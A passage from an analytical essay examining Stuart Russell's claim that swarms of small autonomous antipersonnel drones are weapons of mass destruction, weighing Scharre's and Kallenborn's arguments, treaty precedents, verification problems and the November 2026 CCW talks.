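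In a 2022 article for the World Economic Forum, Russell also urged governments to agree on measures to stop armed groups from converting civilian products, such as drones, into weapons in very large numbers. *Moving Targets*, a 2025 study of drone terrorism from the Combating Terrorism Center, puts the Chinese company DJI's share of the global drone market at about 70 per cent. With so few large sellers, an order for a hundred thousand drones should be fairly easy to spot, though many small orders would be harder to detect.

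Tegmark, by contrast, told The Next Web (2021) that he expects civilians to be both the main users and the main victims of autonomous weapons. If one cost as much as an AK-47, he said, drug cartels would prefer it because the killer would no longer get caught. This is quite plausible, but it requires only one weapon per murder, so it would make assassination more common without bringing anyone closer to killing a city's population.

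### What armed groups have done so far

In the weeks before Scharre's rejoinder, one armed group sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and another attacked a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea with three remote-controlled boats. According to CNAS, Scharre predicted more such attacks, with larger numbers, greater autonomy and eventually swarming. He thought armed groups were unlikely ever to attack on a scale that justified calling the drones weapons of mass destruction.

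Paul Scharre's prediction of more drone attacks has held up. In his May 2018 Carnegie Council talk, *Army of None*, he counted at least 90 countries with drones and described the armed ones that Islamic State was building as crude. The Combating Terrorism Center found that Islamic State's drones did little serious damage, largely because its enemies jammed them, but judged that the threat has grown since. The past success of jamming offers little reassurance about autonomous drones, which can fly without a radio link to an operator.

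Extremists outside war zones have noticed what drones can do in Ukraine. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, report that the number of violent plots involving drones has risen sharply over five years, and that domestic rules on counter-drone defence don't match the threat. Lawfare reports that Voviette Morgan, who is in charge of security for the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, told Congress that drones are now one of the overarching concerns at any sporting event. The rise in plots shows that more people want to use drones, but not that any of them could launch thousands.

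Scharre thinks small groups can do more with drones than his 2017 article might suggest. Writing about the conflict with Iran, Scharre (2026) argued that cheap drones and AI give smaller states and armed groups a chance to "punch above their weight". He had made a similar point to Rodriguez, citing Ukraine, which spent a few tens of millions of dollars on drone boats and damaged or sank warships worth hundreds of millions. But these are cases of weaker forces hitting expensive military targets. He ranks biological weapons well above drones among the technologies that could let a few people kill on an extreme scale.

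Scharre's argument about terrorists is still stronger than Russell's. The thirteen drones used in 2018 were far fewer than the thousands that Russell's case requires, and the plots that worry police today mostly involve one drone or a few.

### Governments as the attackers

Two of Scharre's four objections apply only to terrorists. Russell's step 4 also includes governments, which have factories, budgets and trained forces. Some governments already attack civilians with small drones. In Kherson, a Ukrainian-held city across the Dnipro River from Russian positions, Russian troops hunt and kill civilians at random with drones they steer using an onboard camera. Lawfare compares this "Human Safari" to the attacks by two snipers who terrorised the Washington area in 2002.

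The attacks in Kherson show that an army will use small drones this way, and that the drones can keep killing people in a city that has been at war for years and whose residents expect them. Each drone has a pilot, however, so the killings happen a few at a time, and the attacks are not evidence of what a mass launch would do. They do suggest that at least one army is limited by a shortage of pilots rather than by unwillingness.

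A government could also turn the weapons on its own people. Scharre raised this possibility when Rodriguez asked him whether automation might help a small group hold power. He said dictatorships have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on protesters who were their relatives and neighbours, and autonomous weapons would remove that possibility. He suggested that some of the Eastern bloc's governments might have survived 1989 if they had had enough autonomous weapons. He was talking about rulers staying in power, not about massacres of a million people, but a government attacking its own city would not need to buy weapons on a black market and would already control the air defences.

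## Whether the label fits and whether a ban would work

An attack that killed tens of thousands of people would be mass destruction in the ordinary sense. In step 5 of his argument, Russell goes further and puts small antipersonnel autonomous weapons in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological arms. Governments treat that category differently from all other weapons, but they have never agreed on what belongs in it.

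### Definitions by type and by effect

Kallenborn made the fullest attempt to apply the category to drones in a study for the US Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020). He starts from a review by the researcher Seth Carus, who found 20 definitions of WMD within the US government alone. Kallenborn divides them into definitions by type of weapon and definitions by effect. A definition by type is a list, usually of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is easy to apply and leaves drones out, but it doesn't explain why these weapons are on the list and others aren't. A definition by effect explains this but is too broad, since it also covers the airliners that hijackers flew into buildings on 11 September 2001.

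An early UN definition, which Kallenborn dates to 1946, combines the two. It lists atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, then adds any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect". Kallenborn thinks this fails too, because a handgun would qualify if ricin set the standard. An assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a single pellet of that poison. This reading seems too literal. It makes more sense to judge a weapon by what it can do in the quantities an army might use, and the definition is then compatible with Russell's claim.

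Russell's test is whether one person can kill a million others with a single command. Most of the weapons already on the list would fail it. Chemical weapons killed about 90,000 people in all of the First World War, by Kallenborn's figures. If one autonomous weapon in eight killed someone, as in the earlier example, an attacker would need 720,000 of them to kill 90,000 people and eight million to kill a million. Autonomous weapons could therefore fall far short of Russell's test and still be as destructive as chemical weapons.

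*In Defense of ‘WMD’*, by Kallenborn, uses a much lower threshold. Its rough baseline is 1,000 drones that each carry as much explosive as a hand grenade, though Kallenborn admits that the number is arbitrary. At one death for every eight drones, they would kill 125 people. Even if each successful explosion killed several people, the attack, though terrible, would be far smaller than what Russell has in mind.

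### Weapons that cannot discriminate, or discriminate too well

Since no definition satisfies him, Kallenborn asks why people set WMD apart. He considers how much harm they do, whether they are morally worse than other weapons, and whether they kill in an unusual way, such as by disease or radiation. Drones use ordinary bullets and explosives, so they don't qualify by the way they kill. He argues that they do qualify by harm, because a swarm can be made large enough to pass any casualty threshold. But enough artillery shells could pass it too, so the amount of harm can't be sufficient on its own.

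Kallenborn's case for the label therefore rests mainly on his moral argument. If people choose the targets, he sees no moral difference between a swarm and any other long-range weapon. He applies the label only to armed, fully autonomous swarms, because they can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Their software would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, a soldier from a farmer who owns a rifle, and a soldier who is still fighting from one too badly wounded to fight. He adds that the same conclusion could apply to any lethal autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties, even if the drones don't form a true swarm. The study isn't an entirely independent endorsement, since Kallenborn thanks Russell for feedback on it.

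Russell worries about weapons that discriminate well, whereas the weapons Kallenborn describes are dangerous because they discriminate badly. Russell's 2022 article warns that a properly programmed swarm could kill all the males aged between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic or religious group.

The two claims can both be true. A person's sex and approximate age are often visible, but whether he is a lawful target depends on what he is doing and whether he is wounded or surrendering. Software could therefore be fairly good at recognising men but very bad at recognising lawful targets. Kallenborn himself warns that some states may want swarms as "genocidal weapons", since signs of ethnicity are often physical. But these signs are not always reliable. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, killers often checked identity cards because they could not tell from people's faces who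 was Tutsi.

The difference matters more as the technology improves. Kallenborn says only that autonomous swarms will be indiscriminate for the foreseeable future, and he cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks machines may eventually tell civilians from combatants better than soldiers do. If Arkin is right, Kallenborn's moral reason for the label will disappear, while the selective massacres that Russell fears will become easier. Russell stopped arguing from accidental targeting because of the same weakness. The ability to attack at scale without human operators is a better basis for the label because better software doesn't remove it.

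Kallenborn also finds that swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent because a deterrent has to be reliable, and he cites a count of 537 products on the market for countering aerial drones. He still rates swarms as highly effective against civilians, who have little or no protection. These findings are consistent if the attack is a surprise, but they count against Choussat's idea that weak states would want the drones to threaten enemy cities.

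On balance, the label fits a stockpile of hundreds of thousands of these weapons about as well as it fits chemical weapons, but it doesn't fit a few dozen of them. Step 5 therefore holds only for arsenals larger than any known to exist.

### What the label would change

Calling the weapons WMD would have some immediate legal effects, but not very useful ones. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty forbid states to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the ocean floor. Neither treaty defines the term, so both would apply to autonomous swarms that counted as WMD. However, an attacker does not need to launch small drones at a city from either place.

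UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is more relevant, because it requires governments to keep WMD away from terrorists and other non-state actors. But it covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so Kallenborn suggests it may need updating. In *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Viveros Álvarez accepts that the label might not restrict the weapons immediately, but hopes its stigma would deter states from using them. She also argues that using such a swarm would be an international crime. The label adds little there, because massacring civilians is already a crime whatever the weapon.

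Kallenborn thinks the label could also affect decisions about going to war. In a 2012 Washington Post poll, only 17 per cent of Americans wanted their military involved in Syria, but 63 per cent would support involvement if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its own people. Because the question named chemical weapons specifically, he uses the poll to answer critics who say the term "WMD" misleads the public. But the result also suggests that a particular weapon can alarm people without anyone calling it a WMD.

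Many of those critics have the Iraq War in mind. The United States justified its 2003 invasion partly by accusing Iraq of hiding weapons of mass destruction. The accusation concerned chemical and biological arms, but the phrase made them sound as dangerous as nuclear bombs. If the phrase were used for drones, a government could similarly present a rival's few thousand drones as grounds for war.

A numerical limit might reduce that risk, but it would be easy to get around. Kallenborn concedes that if a treaty limited swarms to 1,000 drones, an adversary might build one with 999. He thinks the limit would still help by making a swarm of 10,000 less likely. But the adversary could build ten swarms of 999 instead. Russell's scenario doesn't require the weapons to communicate, so a useful limit would have to apply to a country's whole stockpile.

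### The precedents Russell relies on

Russell's main precedent for a ban is biological weapons. By his account, a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson in 1966 that these weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. President Richard Nixon became convinced that the weapons would make the United States less secure and renounced them in 1969. Britain then helped start negotiations on what became the Biological Weapons Convention. Russell concludes that both countries have already accepted the argument he is making about autonomous weapons, which is that a country with expensive, powerful armed forces becomes less secure if mass killing becomes cheap.

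But the weapons Nixon gave up weren't very useful. Kallenborn notes that biological weapons depend on the weather and may take days to cause symptoms, whereas armies in Ukraine want autonomy because it helps them in battle every day. Russell's comparison works better for the tiny antipersonnel weapons, which no army is known to rely on. The convention's compliance record is also discouraging. Russell told Crowder that its lack of verification was a big weakness, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after joining.

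The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model. Russell pointed out to Crowder that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find and not very complicated, yet nobody mass-produces the weapons. He explains this partly by the industry's role in enforcing the treaty. If someone orders 500 tons of a chemical that could be turned into a weapon, the company has to find out who the customer is before shipping it. Russell wants drone manufacturers to check their customers in the same way and to report large orders. He also favours software that stops a drone from working outside the country where it was bought. He concedes that people can defeat any such safeguard, but thinks it would still be useful.

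Russell overstated how harshly governments punish violations when he said the international community had come down "extremely hard" on Syria for using small amounts of chemical weapons. President Barack Obama warned Syria in 2012 that using them would change his thinking about intervention, but he ordered no strikes. President Donald Trump ordered strikes in 2017 and 2018. The Chemical Weapons Convention seems to have prevented mass production better than it protected Syrians.

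### Would a ban stop the people it is meant to stop?

Scharre objected in 2017 that a treaty would not keep simple autonomous drones away from terrorists. Russell largely agrees. He told Crowder that armed groups would find it increasingly easy to make the weapons in small quantities, but that a ban would keep large quantities off the market. Scharre's objection therefore doesn't refute the case for a ban meant to prevent massacres by hundreds of thousands of drones, though such a ban might not prevent the smaller attacks that *Slaughterbots* shows, such as the murder of members of Congress.

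Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, had made a broader criticism in August 2015, soon after the AI researchers' open letter. He said a ban was as unrealistic as giving up nuclear weapons would have been at the height of the Cold War. Russell, Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Toby Walsh replied that they wanted an arms control treaty, not unilateral disarmament, and that treaties had limited nuclear weapons during the Cold War. They were right about the history, but a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count missile silos much more easily than they can detect a change in a drone's software.

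Kallenborn identified this difficulty in an article for the Modern War Institute, writing that full autonomy "exists primarily in code". Ukraine can make four million drones a year. Almost all of them are piloted, so a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover them. A country with that many legal drones might be able to make a large share of them autonomous with new software, if the drones had suitable cameras and processors. Customer checks wouldn't help much either, because the government would be the customer.

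Russell spent more than a decade working on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but he has no complete answer to the problem of verifying a ban on autonomous weapons. Kallenborn offers two partial answers. Inspectors could look for groups of armed drones too large for people to control, and investigators could examine crashed drones. The second method worked in Zaporizhzhia, but it provides evidence only after an attack, and a state could hide its drones' autonomy by encrypting the code.

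A ban could make a large attack harder to prepare. Companies couldn't openly sell the weapons, armies couldn't train with them in public, and a government hiding hundreds of thousands of weapons would have to keep many people quiet. But a ban probably wouldn't stop a determined state from building them, and states are the most likely attackers on this scale.

### Banning only the small ones

Russell's fallback is a much narrower ban. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. They considered a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, which would rule out small antipersonnel weapons but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell had mentioned a similar partial ban to Crowder two years earlier.

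The model for a ban is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. A Russian engineer had designed a new bullet that exploded inside its victim, and Russia's diplomats feared it would start an arms race. They called a meeting where countries agreed to ban exploding projectiles below 400 grams, and Russell says the ban still roughly holds.

This proposal fits Russell's argument better than a total ban does, because his claim about mass destruction does not apply to weapons such as autonomous submarines. Governments would also give up less, since none is known to have the weapons the proposal would ban. If manufacturers had to make every weapon large, an attacker would need hundreds of shipping containers rather than one to move a million of them.

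A size limit doesn't entirely solve the verification problem, though. If small piloted drones remain legal, inspectors can weigh a drone but still have to find out whether its software can choose targets. Banning all small armed drones would avoid this, but Russia and Ukraine would have to give up weapons they use every day.

Russell calls the compromise better than nothing but far from ideal. He thinks it would establish in practice that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller and cheaper weapons, and a black market would probably emerge. He believes the bans on biological and chemical weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. The chemical ban even forbids armies from using irritants that police in many countries may use.

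These are reasonable worries, but they rely partly on the moral argument that Russell thought wouldn't persuade the major powers. If mass destruction is the main danger, a size limit those powers accepted would do more to prevent it than a total ban they rejected.

### What governments agreed in November 2026

The CCW's members had a chance to begin negotiating a treaty at a review conference in Geneva that opened on 16 November 2026. Their expert group had adopted possible elements for an agreement in September. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states were willing to negotiate on that basis. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027.

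The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November and did not agree to negotiate. Its members decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it would be binding. They gave themselves until 2028, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

Most of the countries had wanted to go further and agree binding rules. In the middle of the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). AFP reported only that a majority favoured binding rules (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Support has clearly grown since 2022, when Russell counted 30 countries in favour of a ban, although the numbers aren't strictly comparable because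 a binding agreement could regulate the weapons without banning them.

Russia was the main obstacle. The most detailed account is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from an advocacy group that wants a treaty. At around two in the morning, delegates were considering a text that would have required them to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening earlier drafts. The conference president, Julien Thoni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", but didn't name them.

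The expert group's work does little to address Russell's main concern. Aurel Sari analyses the group's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026). The definition covers "one or more weapons" operating together with other technology but specifies no size or number, so it treats a single autonomous tank and a swarm of 100,000 tiny drones alike. Thoni said the next talks should determine which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which states can regulate. That returns the discussion to the legal questions Russell has been trying to move beyond since 2015.

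A Red Cross proposal would come closer to what he wants. In August the ICRC (2026) recommended that any binding agreement prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. This would cover small antipersonnel weapons without requiring agreement on a weight threshold, and armies could still use autonomous weapons against radars and tanks. It would still be difficult to check what a drone's software can do.

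In December 2017 Russell told Crowder that the odds of a ban within ten years were "less than 50/50", and named Russia as the country most likely to obstruct the talks. He was right about Russia, and the ten years end in December 2027, before the CCW's new deadline. But his forecast was cautious, since "less than 50/50" covers a 45 per cent chance of a ban as well as a 5 per cent chance.

Russell had already suggested in 2022 that supporters of a ban might turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a decision, or negotiate outside the UN, as supporters of the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines did. Either route would get around Russia's veto, but Russia wouldn't have to join the treaty. Kallenborn counts 32 states that stayed out of the landmine treaty, including China, Russia and the United States. If those three also refused to join a ban on autonomous weapons,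 the ban wouldn't bind some of the countries best able to make them by the million.
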